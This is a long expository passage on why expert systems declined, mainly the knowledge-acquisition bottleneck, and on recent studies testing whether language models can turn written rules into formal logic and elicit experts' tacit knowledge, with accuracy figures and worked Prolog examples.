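The chemical company DuPont largely did without knowledge engineers. Rounds's *Small Tailored Expert Systems for Private Companies* describes a program that began there in October 1985. Employees who already used personal computers took a two-day course in one of a few simple tools, then wrote small expert systems for their own use. Ed Mahler, who ran the program, said in April 1987 that it had trained about 800 people, who had written hundreds of applications. He put the return on investment at around 700% a year. *Technology*, a Time article from about the same period, reports that DuPont had 200 systems in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990.

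Ingersoll Rand, a machinery manufacturer, trained about 65 employees for four days each. They soon finished two systems. One had about 700 rules, nearly as many as R1's first working version, and the other had about 1,500. About a dozen smaller ones were under way.

An expert who writes rules for personal use doesn't need an interviewer and can fix a mistake as soon as it appears. A missing rule also does less harm, because the user knows enough to notice it. These systems were closer to spreadsheets than to MYCIN, whose intended users knew less than its authors did. Mahler's figures come from the person responsible for the program, and they don't show how many of the systems were still used after their authors left the job. But together with d'Agapeyeff's examples, they suggest that elicitation often wasn't a serious obstacle when the task was small and the expert was willing.

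### Why companies stopped using them

Gill provides the best evidence of what happened to the systems themselves. He took a 1987 catalog of commercial applications, traced an important subset by telephone, and collected detailed information on each. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving.

Gill found that the systems' short lives were generally not due to poor technical performance or a failure to meet economic goals. The main reasons were managerial:

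- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The company had trouble moving from development to maintenance.
- The organization's priorities changed.

This counts against the simple explanation that expert systems failed because they didn't work or didn't pay. It is weaker evidence against a broader version of the bottleneck argument. If the developers leave and nobody else can revise the rules, the company can no longer add to the system's knowledge, even if a manager would call the problem staff turnover. Two of Gill's four reasons at least partly involve this kind of loss.

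The catalog also listed only applications that had got far enough for somebody to report them, so it probably left out projects that stalled because the engineer could not elicit the expert's knowledge. Gill's results are therefore better evidence about maintenance than about elicitation.

Other evidence supports his finding about economics. Feigenbaum told the 2018 meeting that maintaining XCON cost Digital $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. Time put the savings from XCON at $25 million a year, about nine times as much. Denny Brown of Teknowledge described a system for General Motors' finance company, which had only two people who could tell from a car dealer's accounts that the dealer was heading for bankruptcy. Shortly before the system was ready for testing, one dealer's bankruptcy cost the company $8 million. When the developers ran the program on that dealer's past accounts, it detected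 the problem in accounts from well before the bankruptcy.

Brown added that it took Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI to build such systems, and that getting the knowledge was difficult. Haigh also emphasizes the shortage of skilled people. Companies bought software to automate expertise, then had to hire new experts to maintain it, whose wages the boom had driven up. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. It could afford them because XCON dealt with nearly every computer it sold, but few companies had such a valuable task to automate.

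### Selling an engine without knowledge

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came out of university and industrial laboratories, and startups began selling both at about the same time. The database companies prospered, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

A company that bought an expert-system shell, an inference engine with an empty knowledge base, still had to find the knowledge to put in it, whereas a company buying a database already had customer records and orders. Senator argues that shells were not a viable business because acquiring and representing the knowledge was the major cost, and customers wanted products that already contained it. Feigenbaum came to a similar view. "We were selling reasoning, not answers," he told the meeting, although he had argued since the 1970s that a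 program's power comes mainly from its knowledge.

Databases, however, also had a common language, SQL, while each expert-system tool had its own notation. They replaced systems that companies already had, so computing managers understood their purpose. Feigenbaum remembered trying to move IntelliCorp's software from Shell's research group into Shell's regular operations. The head of the computing department thought he was crazy to want Lisp on the company's machines. Research groups liked to experiment, but computing staff worried about losing their jobs if a new program brought down a system the business depended on.

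An expert system that did not work with the company's databases was of limited use. In Senator's example, several employees may handle an airline reservation over several days, so the shared record matters more than any one decision about it. Database companies could also add rules to their own products. In the mid-1980s, some Oracle employees attended Feigenbaum's day-long tutorial, and by the afternoon coffee break they had decided that they could build the technology into Oracle's system and didn't need the expert-system companies. Rule processing later became a feature of Oracle and other databases.

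Some of the old vendors found another market in business-rules software. Harmon recalled that the field had big conferences around 2008 to 2010, and that the bank Wells Fargo had a team of about 300 people working on its rules. He said these rules were easy to capture because they were already in a rulebook, so nobody had to draw them out of an expert.

Business-rules software comes close to a natural experiment. Its engines were much the same as those in expert systems and often came from the same companies, but they sold better once customers no longer needed to elicit the knowledge. This suggests elicitation had limited the market for expert systems. The evidence isn't conclusive, because business-rules software also fitted better into ordinary company systems, which removed a second obstacle.

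### Breadth and the turn to learning

The work of writing and maintaining rules mattered most for systems that needed to cover a broad field. Hayes-Roth estimated that expert performance in a narrow area took 500 to 1,000 rules, and that expertise in a whole profession took about 10,000. If those 10,000 changed as fast as XCON's, somebody would have to revise 5,000 of them every year. Builders therefore kept to narrow tasks, which limited the value of their systems. Senator points out that even a program that solved medical diagnosis would not have helped doctors much, because diagnosis is a small part of their work. A program that did more of the job would have needed many more rules.

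Researchers responded by looking for ways to avoid writing rules by hand. In 1987 the main American AI conference grouped its papers on machine learning with those on knowledge acquisition. Around 1990 many researchers took up case-based reasoning, in which a program finds a similar past case and adapts its solution. Senator counted titles at a separate conference for deployed AI applications and found "expert" or "knowledge" in as many as 11 of 16 in 1993, but in at most 4 of 17 two years later. By then "expert system" had disappeared from titles at the research conference, so researchers apparently moved on before the people building applications did. Part of this was only a change of name, since Feigenbaum's own laboratory had switched to "knowledge-based systems".

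The bottleneck gave researchers a good reason to want programs that learned from data, but such programs did not cause the decline of expert systems in the late 1980s, because they could not yet replace them for most tasks. Reid Smith, who had worked on expert systems at the oil-services company Schlumberger, said in another session of the Computer History Museum meeting that he had never seen enough labeled examples in those years to train a system in the modern way, and Feigenbaum agreed. Neural networks returned to prominence only in the 2010s, after the internet had made examples plentiful and computers had become thousands of times more powerful. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the cheap computers that supplanted expert systems also gave neural-network researchers the computing power they needed.

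Feigenbaum described the move from explained cases to labeled examples as one from gold bars to gold dust. His group had wanted a doctor's expertise in one piece, including the rules of good judgment, and a few hundred cases were enough if the doctor explained each one. A program that learns to recognize skin diseases from photographs needs perhaps 100,000 examples, but each requires only a label. Experts still have to supply the labels, but they don't have to explain how they know.

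## Can a language model turn written knowledge into formal rules?

Business-rules software spared companies the interviews, but somebody still had to translate the rulebook into a notation the software could run. Skilled people can do this well. In 1986, Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues encoded the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a programming language built around if-then rules (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, *Confidently Wrong*, 2026). *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) describes a hand translation of tax statutes into Prolog that answers all of its test cases correctly.

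Language models can now draft formal rules from written text in seconds, and most of the rules a good model drafts will run. It is much harder to determine whether they mean the same as the text.

### From a document to a program

Researchers usually give the model a series of small jobs and use ordinary software to check the results in between. The steps are roughly these:

1. Split the document into single requirements. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, got the best results when the model worked from whole paragraphs, because single sentences often depended on qualifiers nearby.
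2. Fix a vocabulary, which is the list of facts that the rules may mention. If one rule uses `student` and another uses `enrolled_learner`, the engine will not connect them.
3. Generate the rules. The model may write them in Prolog, which searches backward from a goal much as MYCIN did, or in the logic of an automatic solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. Datla and colleagues designed a small language of their own, in which each rule is a record with fields for who must comply, the conditions, the exceptions and the source.
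4. Check the syntax, then run the rules on test cases.
5. Send any errors back to the model for repair, and run the rules again.

Repair works well for errors that stop a program from running. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) allowed three rounds of repair on programs for the Z3 solver. Afterwards, every program from Claude Sonnet 4.6 was usable, but 29% of those from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B were unusable.

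### An exception in the wrong place

Government benefits are an obvious use for this pipeline. Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University, describes four experiments with the rules for food assistance and Medicaid in seven American states, including one in which models had to write the eligibility code. An invented and much simpler rule is enough to show what can go wrong:

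> To qualify, a person must earn no more than $1,500 a month. Full-time students do not qualify unless they care for a child under six.

A correct Prolog version needs two rules. The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", a semicolon means "or", and `\+` means "not".

```
qualifies(P) :- low_income(P), \+ barred(P).
barred(P) :- student(P), \+ cares_for_young_child(P).
```

A person qualifies if they have a low income and are not barred, and they are barred if they are a student who does not care for a young child. The following version also runs:

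```
qualifies(P) :- (low_income(P) ; cares_for_young_child(P)), \+ student(P).
```

Here the exception lifts the income limit instead of the bar on students. As a result, the program wrongly rejects a student with a low income and a young child, and wrongly accepts a well-paid person with a young child who is not a student.

The two programs agree on the other six of the eight possible combinations of income, student status and child care. They agree about everyone who does not care for a young child, so a tester who tried only such applicants would find nothing wrong, however many they tried.

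### Missing rules and wrong rules

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes two things a translation needs, coverage and faithfulness. Coverage means the formal rules represent every relevant requirement in the text. Faithfulness means the source text justifies each rule, so that the rule means the same as the requirement it encodes. The faulty benefit program fails on faithfulness. A program that tested only income would fail on coverage, because it would omit the sentence about students.

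Neither a syntax check nor a solver can detect these failures by itself. A syntax check shows only that a program follows Prolog's grammar, which all three programs do. A solver can find contradictions between rules or work out what follows from them, but it processes only the formulas, so it can't check them against the English. It would find no contradiction in the faulty program, which is consistent and would be a sensible rule for a different benefit.

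*Formal Policy Enforcement* proposes numbering the requirements and linking each one to its rules, which makes it easy to spot a requirement with no rule or a rule with no requirement. The links do not reveal the misplaced exception, because the faulty rule is linked to a requirement. To catch that kind of error, another model translates the rule back into English without seeing the original text. Here it might write that people who are not students qualify if they have a low income or care for a young child, and a reader could see that this differs from the original.

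Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) go one step further in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They translate a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver then compares the two formal versions by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false. They tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. As an independent check, they had a smaller language model compare the original English with the back-translation. By this measure, meaning changed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much among rules that failed the solver's comparison as among those that passed.

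Passing is still weak evidence that the formal version matches the text. If the model accurately describes the faulty benefit program, translating that description will produce the same faulty program, and the solver will find no difference. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that two formal versions can agree even when both misrepresent the text. A person or another model can catch the mistake only by comparing the description with the original sentence.

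### Laws and contracts

In *Fighting the Knowledge Representation Bottleneck with Large Language Models* (2024), Billi, Pisano and Sanchi tested GPT-4o on an existing Prolog system for European arrest warrants. They gave the model some of the system's rules and facts, asked it to encode further provisions, and told it not to introduce new facts. All the rules it wrote ran, and 23 of their 27 conditions matched the human expert's version.

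One provision lets a country refuse to hand over a resident who has a sentence to serve, if the country undertakes to carry out the sentence itself. GPT-4o included the undertaking as a condition, while the expert left it out as implicit, and either choice is defensible. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o to revise this condition, it wrote a rule that checks the offence against a list containing the placeholders `offence1`, `offence2` and `offence3`. It added a comment that the user should substitute real offences, and no real offence can satisfy the condition until someone does.

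Wang and colleagues set a more demanding test in June 2026, using clauses from real nondisclosure agreements. Given a clause and a statement, the system had to decide whether the statement follows from the clause, contradicts it, or does neither. A model translated both into logic and Z3 worked out the answer. For comparison, the researchers also asked each model to answer directly:

| Model | Direct answer correct | Translation and solver correct |
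|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 42.1% |

Translating the text into logic helped Claude but hurt the other four models, two of which did worse than the 48% that always answering "neither" would have scored. Wang and colleagues concluded that this translation was the primary bottleneck in such systems.

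Some of the errors were invented rules. For a clause about returning materials on request, a model added rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract, neither of which the clause mentions. It is understandable that models added rules, because contracts rely on unwritten assumptions. For example, one clause covers information disclosed in any form. A lawyer would naturally conclude that this includes speech, but strict logic allows that only if another rule states that speech is a form of disclosure.

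When the researchers relabeled an existing set of examples by strict logic, they changed 71 from "follows" to "neither" for reasons like this. Even trained annotators agreed on only 81% of examples. So part of the measured error reflects uncertainty about what a faithful translation should contain.

Simpson and colleagues report better results from a system that their company, Aethis, is developing, in which language models write the rules and a solver applies them. On 949 cases from nine published legal tasks, the system was more accurate than each of three leading models answering directly, by up to 41 percentage points on some tasks. It also got a perfect score on 225 scenarios that Simpson and colleagues created, but that score is little evidence of how well the models translate text into rules, because the answers were judged against the same formal rules the solver used.

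### Policies and insurance plans

Datla and colleagues worked with four documents about AI and privacy: part of the EU's AI Act, an American risk-management framework, the American health-privacy rule (HIPAA), and a Microsoft standard. People marked the passages that contained requirements and wrote their own version of the rules. Their pipeline produced at least one rule for 55% of the marked passages in the AI Act and for 71% to 76% of those in the other documents.

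This is a generous measure of coverage. A passage may contain three requirements, and one rule is enough for it to count.

The choice of model made a large difference. In a comparison that added automatic review and repair, GPT-5-mini covered 94% of passages and GPT-4o-mini 80%. But the conditions in GPT-5-mini's rules averaged only 0.43 for how closely they matched the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 scored by another language model. Some of the gap may come from differences in wording. Datla and colleagues also list real failures, including nested exceptions, lost qualifiers, and rules that blur the difference between "may", "should" and "shall".

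Their rules are also less formal than the word "executable" suggests. The record has a fixed structure, but the conditions, exceptions and requirements inside it are English phrases that any program enforcing the rule still has to interpret. Translation into this format is easier because part of the work is left to that program.

Health insurance provides a cleaner test of what translation loses. In January 2026, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, had GPT-4.1 write rules from seven insurance plans. For each medical procedure, the model first listed yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is surgical. It then wrote rules that used them. Under one rule, for example, the plan covers a procedure as virtual care if it is telemedicine, takes place in real time with sound and video, and the patient is at home. A conventional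 inference engine applied the rules to 814 procedures under each plan, and the researchers compared the results with decisions that people had made:

| Method | Text supplied | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 answers directly | whole plan | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 writes rules, engine applies them | selected passages | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 answers directly | selected passages | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini answers directly | selected passages | 94% |

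The rules did better than a model that had to read the whole plan. But with the same model and the same passages, using rules lowered accuracy from 92% to 87%. In 73.5% of the errors, the rule that fired was wrong because it left out the relevant attribute, often when the list of attributes was long. In the rest, the model had written too few rules for any to apply.

### Short sentences that are hard to translate

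Software engineers face a related problem when they need to prove that a system will always meet its written requirements. For this they use temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (August 2026), Newcomb and Ochoa gave 15 real requirements to six models, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand against their own translations.

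About three quarters of the formulas were right. GPT-5.2 did best, with 83% correct on the first try, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 75%. GPT-5-mini was last with 63%.

The length of a requirement was a poor guide to its difficulty. All six models got a long requirement about retrying a failed connection right every time, apparently because its wording followed the structure of the logic. They were right only 17% of the time on a short one, which allows manual override except during two special conditions. GPT-5-mini's formula permitted override if automatic mode was selected and neither special condition was active. In ordinary English, "allowed except" also means "forbidden in the exceptional case". The formula left out that prohibition, so a system that permitted override during a special condition would still satisfy it.

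Newcomb and Ochoa counted 137 errors, and some formulas contained several. The most common was leaving out part of the requirement, which happened 32 times. In 23 cases the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement. Only two errors were in the syntax.

People make such mistakes too, and checking software accepts them just as readily. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, show their models a sample translation before asking for a new one. In the English text, a woman called Rina is either dependent on caffeine or a student, but not both. The sample formula means the exact opposite, that she is both or neither. If a benchmark's reference answers contain similar mistakes, a model can lose points for a correct translation.

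Hou and colleagues, also publishing in August 2026, wanted a small, inexpensive translator. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 translate each training text ten times and used a solver to group equivalent versions. If most versions fell into one group, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a version from that group. If the versions were more divided, they asked a model to choose between the two largest groups. If the versions were too scattered, they combined the top two or dropped the text. On short logic puzzles, training raised Qwen's first-try accuracy from 15.6% to 44.1%. With ten tries, the trained model got at least one right 55% of the time.

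These numbers come from a small model with an older teacher. Most of the other translators in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026, so the best current models probably make fewer mistakes. The results are more useful for showing which mistakes the usual checks miss than for estimating how often current models make them.

### Facts without a source document

A model can also write down what it learned in training, without a source document. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) describes a program that gives a model a topic, such as Plato, and asks for related concepts and the relations between them. The program then asks about each of those concepts and stores the answers in Prolog. In a version of the experiment that began in 2025, Garrido-Merchán and Puente checked 250 statements on 25 topics from history,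 literature and philosophy against reference works. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 99.2% right and GPT-4.1 got 99.6%.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente also tried to automate the checking by looking up 76 facts in Wikidata, a public database. The check confirmed only 36, but most of the apparent contradictions came from errors in the checker. For example, it matched *Hamlet* to the 1948 film and rejected Shakespeare as the author. After correcting for such mix-ups, they put the accuracy at 96.8%.

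They estimated that GPT-4.1 could produce about 25,000 facts in an hour for $10.50. At that rate, as many facts as there are assertions in Cyc would cost about $10,500, a tiny fraction of what Cyc cost. But this comparison overstates the model's achievement, because Cyc's builders wanted knowledge that reference works leave out, and the model produced facts that anyone can look up. Most of these facts also only link two things, such as a book and its author. MYCIN could not have diagnosed an infection from such facts, because its rules had to combine several signs. The experiment also did not measure how much of the subject was missing, because a sample of statements can only show how many are true.

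### Who chooses the vocabulary?

The hardest part of the MYCIN team's work had been naming the field's concepts. In many of the translation experiments, people did this before the model began translating. Billi and colleagues controlled which facts the rules could mention. Hou and colleagues supplied the names and types that each formula could use. Amrollahi and colleagues sketched a vocabulary for each area of law by hand, had a model expand it, and edited the result. Their experiments therefore test how well a model encodes rules after people have done some of the hardest work.

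When models had to choose the terms themselves, they often chose badly. Newcomb and Ochoa found 29 badly formulated propositions, nearly as many as the omissions. The models often packed several conditions into one term, or invented separate terms for a successful and an unsuccessful connection when one term and "not" would have been enough. Their logic was often better than their terms. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest that engineers could supply the terms in advance, which would probably help, but people would then have to do that part of the work.

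Other researchers use models to build the vocabulary itself. An ontology is a formal list of a field's concepts and the relations between them. In *Development of Ontological Knowledge Bases by Leveraging Large Language Models*, Le, Abel and Gouspillou (2026) built an ontology for selling vehicles, which describes customers and their circumstances. They report that using language models made construction significantly faster and the result more consistent. This is a single case study, and one author works for a vehicle-sales company.

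Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, start from an ontology and lexicon that people have already built. When their language analyzer meets a word or concept it can't handle, a language model proposes a new entry, and software checks the entry against the ontology's constraints. If the ontology allows only living things to eat, for example, the software could reject an entry that has a car eating, but not one that fits the constraints and gives the word a wrong meaning. Nirenburg and colleagues describe their test as an initial experiment and their larger aim as removing the "knowledge bottleneck".

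### What the rules cost to produce

Finding and fixing a model's mistakes takes labor, but accuracy alone does not show how much labor the model saves. Billi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Newcomb and Ochoa measured accuracy and did not time anyone. Hou and colleagues also measured speed and found that their small model was about four times as fast as Claude Sonnet 3.7. Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimated only the price of using the model.

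Machine time is certainly no longer a serious constraint. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (November 2026) reports that models with downloadable weights turned 714 sentences of policy into 1,148 rules about who may see or change what. This took about 20 minutes, or roughly a second per rule, on a server with two consumer graphics cards. Translating the rules back to check them took another three minutes. R1's first working version had fewer rules and took most of a person-year, although that included finding out what the rules should be.

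The large savings that Pokharel and colleagues report come from running the rules, not from writing them. They report that checking 11,000 procedures costs $22 with the rule engine and $9,680 with GPT-4.1 reading selected passages. The second figure looks too high, because 88 cents per procedure would buy 440,000 tokens (word fragments) of input at the listed price, and the model had at most ten short passages to read.

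Their calculation also leaves out a large amount of expert work. About 20 certified medical coding specialists produced 1.84 million labeled examples to teach a program which passages decide whether a plan covers a procedure. They did not have to write rules, but the company still needed their knowledge. The calculation includes $2,680 for computer time to train the program and nothing for the specialists.

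Only Datla and colleagues compare the model's cost with the human labor of writing rules. Their pipeline produced 385 distinct rules from the four documents for about $20, or five cents a rule. They estimate that an experienced annotator needs five to eight minutes per rule, or 32 to 51 hours for the whole set. Nobody timed the two methods side by side, and the comparison leaves out the hours a person would need to check the model's rules.

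If the estimate is about right, the pipeline saved roughly a week of work on four documents. That is useful but small compared with what Digital spent on maintaining XCON. Copying clear requirements into simple records was probably never the main expense.

The possible savings are much larger for knowledge that needs full logic. Project Halo's professional teams spent about $10,000 a page encoding their chemistry textbook. But their rules had to work together to answer new exam questions, which is a much harder test than matching an annotator's version of one requirement at a time.

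## Can a language model recover what experts have not written down?

A formal rule can match its source text perfectly and still differ from the rule experts follow. D'Agapeyeff gives an example from a bank's prototype expert system on the law of small estates. The law reduced the formalities, such as probate (proving a will in court), for estates worth less than £5,000. A conventional program would have applied that limit strictly, but an expert at the bank would not. The bank already had safeguards for estates up to £5,000, so it might as well treat one of £5,200 the same way.

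A language model that reads only the statute will write a rule with a limit of £5,000. That rule matches the statute, but it would require the full formalities for the estate of £5,200.

The model might learn of the bank's practice in three ways. It may have absorbed the practice in training, if people have written about such practices. It could interview the expert. Or it could infer the practice from the bank's files on past estates.

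### What a model already knows

Language models learn from far more than textbooks, including websites such as Reddit, where people talk about their work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) argues that models pick up some tacit knowledge this way. A model asked for an email refusing an employee a raise will probably write a professional and conciliatory one. No programmer has defined either tone, but the model has seen many examples of people turning down requests at work.

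Writing such an email is different from stating the rules for it. A model asked how experts make a decision may repeat the neat after-the-fact accounts in textbooks.

In *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach (2025) interviewed both ChatGPT and two human experts about a fantasy role-playing game. They then compared ontologies that people had built from the interviews with ontologies based on ChatGPT's suggestions. Interviewing ChatGPT took less time and produced better-organized answers, but ChatGPT was worse at building ontologies and missed a lot of information that people captured. They therefore recommended replacing the expert with a model but keeping the human knowledge engineer.

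The evidence for replacing the expert with a language model is weak. One of the journal's reviewers asked whether anybody had checked ChatGPT's quick answers. The reviewers also objected that the experiment covered only two experts, one game and one model, and the journal rejected the paper. The game's rules are also in print, so ChatGPT could have done well without knowing anything that experts had not written down.

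### Interviews conducted by a model

A language model can ask experts for knowledge that is missing from its training data. Most tests of this come from software engineering, where an interviewer has to find out what a client wants a program to do. Clients, like experts, leave out much of what they know until somebody asks.

In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had seven models interview clients, played by GPT-5.1, about 101 planned websites. A client might begin by asking for a site that searches for stocks and generates reports. The remaining details, such as the format of the reports, were on a hidden list, and the client revealed them when the model asked suitable questions.

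The best interviewer uncovered only 32% of the hidden requirements. The models found a moderate share of the requirements about content and interaction but almost none of those about visual style. Prompting the models to reason step by step made their questions more efficient but did not reliably help them uncover more requirements.

This test was easy in one respect, because every answer already existed in words. The models failed because they did not generate questions to elicit those answers. Knowledge engineers new to a field often made the same mistake.

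In *From Chat to Interview*, the same group (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) then gave the interviewer a tree of topics that experienced analysts ask about. A model builds the tree from written requirements for other websites, and people supply only the top level (interaction, content and style). Below that come topics such as search, then details such as filters and sorting. During the interview, the model starts with the branches that seem most relevant and drops those the client does not need. This raised the share of hidden requirements it uncovered by up to 33%.

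The developers of MOLE and SALT had to build in the right questions themselves, whereas here a language model did most of the work of choosing them. The model had an advantage because people have written about the subject at length.

Models have also interviewed people. *LLMREI* (2025) reports that GPT-4o performed about as well as human interviewers, but did not always elicit every requirement and needed human help with complex or specialized ones. *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents* (Roudiere and Lento, 2026) reports that GPT-4o captured about 70% of the intended requirements in 33 simulated interviews. That figure is hard to compare with the 32% in the other test, which counted only what the client had left unsaid.

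Roudiere and Lento tried the method on employees describing their own work. Their consulting firm wants its consultants to report every three months on what they did for clients and what went wrong. After a year it had received only a quarter of the 1,200 reports it expected, and a third of those needed further feedback. The new system uses three copies of a fairly small model, Gemma 3 27B. One asks the questions, another drafts the report, and the third scores the draft against a list of requirements and suggests what to ask next.

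Twelve consultants finished their reports in 94 minutes on average, down from four to five hours. Gemma scored these reports slightly higher than the firm's best handwritten ones, at 6.84 out of 10 against 6.47, but it had also drafted them. The consultants had to proofread the drafts because they occasionally contained invented material. Seven of the 12 locked the section on their tasks to make the program move on.

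This is a real saving, but it applies to knowledge that the consultants could always have described and had not yet written down. An interview, whoever conducts it, will not help much with the physician who told Johnson he did not know how he made a diagnosis.

A language model can infer needs that nobody stated in an interview. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) had a model do this from interview transcripts. Domain experts thought that, on average, 75% of the inferred needs offered useful automation or could save time. However, a useful suggestion may come from the model and not from anything the interviewee knew.

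Another approach is to show the expert a draft program's mistakes, as d'Agapeyeff did. A language model could write such drafts much faster than an engineer. For example, a draft could apply the £5,000 limit to an estate of £5,200, and the bank's expert could then object. The interview experiments relied mainly on questions instead.

### Steps derived from what tutors did

Experts who cannot explain a skill still use it, so a record of their work may contain what an interview misses. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They used online tutoring conversations from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2024). Each conversation ends with a mistake by a pupil in first to fifth grade, and is paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would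 have given. In one problem, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the pupil answers that Mike has ten left. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point, while the expert suggests drawing four cookies and erasing three.

In the earlier project, researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their accounts into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Each step came with a list of options. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write three alternative sets of steps. It wrote the first using only its training. For the second, it was given 320 of the conversations, with both tutors' replies. For the third, it was given the same conversations but had to produce exactly three steps, as in the experts' version.

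They compared the sets in two ways. GPT-4o used each set to reply to 122 mistakes it had not seen before. Separately, people with no experience of tutoring mathematics studied one set each, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o then scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and scored the model's replies for sounding human as well. These are the average results:

| Guidance | Model's gain over no guidance | Novices' shortfall against experts | Number of novices |
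|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.84 | 99 |
| Steps that experts stated | 0.47 | 0.43 | 87 |
| Steps from GPT-4o's training alone | 0.43 | 0.48 | 85 |
| Steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 | 94 |
| Steps from conversations, no limit | 0.72 | −0.09 | 91 |

The steps drawn from conversations, with no limit on their number, scored highest in both tests. They scored about 0.25 points higher than the experts' stated steps when the model used them, and about 0.52 points higher when novices did. Novices who studied them scored about as well as the experts, with a margin of error from 0.6 points worse to 0.8 points better.

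The steps GPT-4o produced from its training alone did about as well as those the experts stated. For a subject as widely discussed as teaching arithmetic to children, asking the model was apparently as good as interviewing four experts.

Most of the advantage of the steps from conversations was in tone. Novices who studied these steps scored 0.82 points higher on caring than those who studied the experts' steps, but not significantly higher on usefulness. When the model used them, the gains were 0.45 for caring and 0.17 for usefulness, the latter just short of statistical significance. The reason is fairly clear from the steps. GPT-4o's second step is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and its eighth and last is to finish with encouragement. The experts' version mentions encouraging the pupil only as one of about ten strategies.

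Cho and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can find things that one set of interviews left out or buried in a list. It is weaker evidence that a model can state what no expert could. They interpret their results as support for Polanyi's view that we know more than we can tell, but many people can tell a tutor to praise effort. When the researchers gave GPT-4o general teaching tips from two American colleges' websites, its replies scored about as well overall as they did with the steps derived from conversations. The derived steps scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher for usefulness, so they contained something specific to mathematics, while the general tips did at least as well for caring. In a repeat that let GPT-4o search all 420 conversations in the training set, the derived steps scored better overall.

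The scoring is another reason for caution. GPT-4o wrote the steps, wrote many of the replies and marked them all. It rated the replies it wrote using the steps from conversations almost 0.7 points higher than the expert teachers' replies. Marking by Grok, another company's model, gave similar results. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their ranking correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall, but at only 0.54 for usefulness, the quality that matters most for learning. No pupil saw the new replies, so nobody knows whether they would have helped.

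GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Cho and colleagues repeated the test of its replies with two Claude models from late 2025. The steps from conversations again did better than the experts' steps. But they were no longer significantly better than the steps from training alone, perhaps because the newer models' training already covered most of what they could have learned from the conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, wrote steps that did worse than the experts'.

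The result resembles that of the soybean experiment, in which rules learned from cases beat the rules pathologists had stated. The language model needed less preparation, since nobody had to define 41 characteristics of a tutoring session, and it produced instructions that novices could read and follow. But expert teachers still had to write their own reply to each mistake, because the original tutoring records contained only novices' replies. They demonstrated their skill instead of explaining it, which is easier but still takes time.

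### Passing on a skill without stating it

A company may already have a record of its best workers' skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a business-software company whose agents answered small firms' technical questions by chat. From late 2020, the company gave some agents an assistant built on a GPT model, which suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The developers had trained the assistant on past chats, each labeled with its outcome and whether the agent was a top performer.

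The study covers 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the assistant. Those who used it resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. When the assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it.

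The model learned the best agents' skill from their chats and used it to make suggestions to other agents, so the company never had to find out what the best agents did differently. This avoids both elicitation and encoding, but it leaves no rule for anyone to read or correct.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the top performers' skill. The assistant also gave agents quick access to documents and improved their English, which mattered because most of them worked in the Philippines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment on professional writing in which ChatGPT also helped the weakest writers most, though it had not been trained on a particular firm's best employees. A large gain for weak workers therefore does not by itself show that a model has captured what strong workers know. The change in how agents wrote is better evidence, though the researchers call it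 only suggestive.

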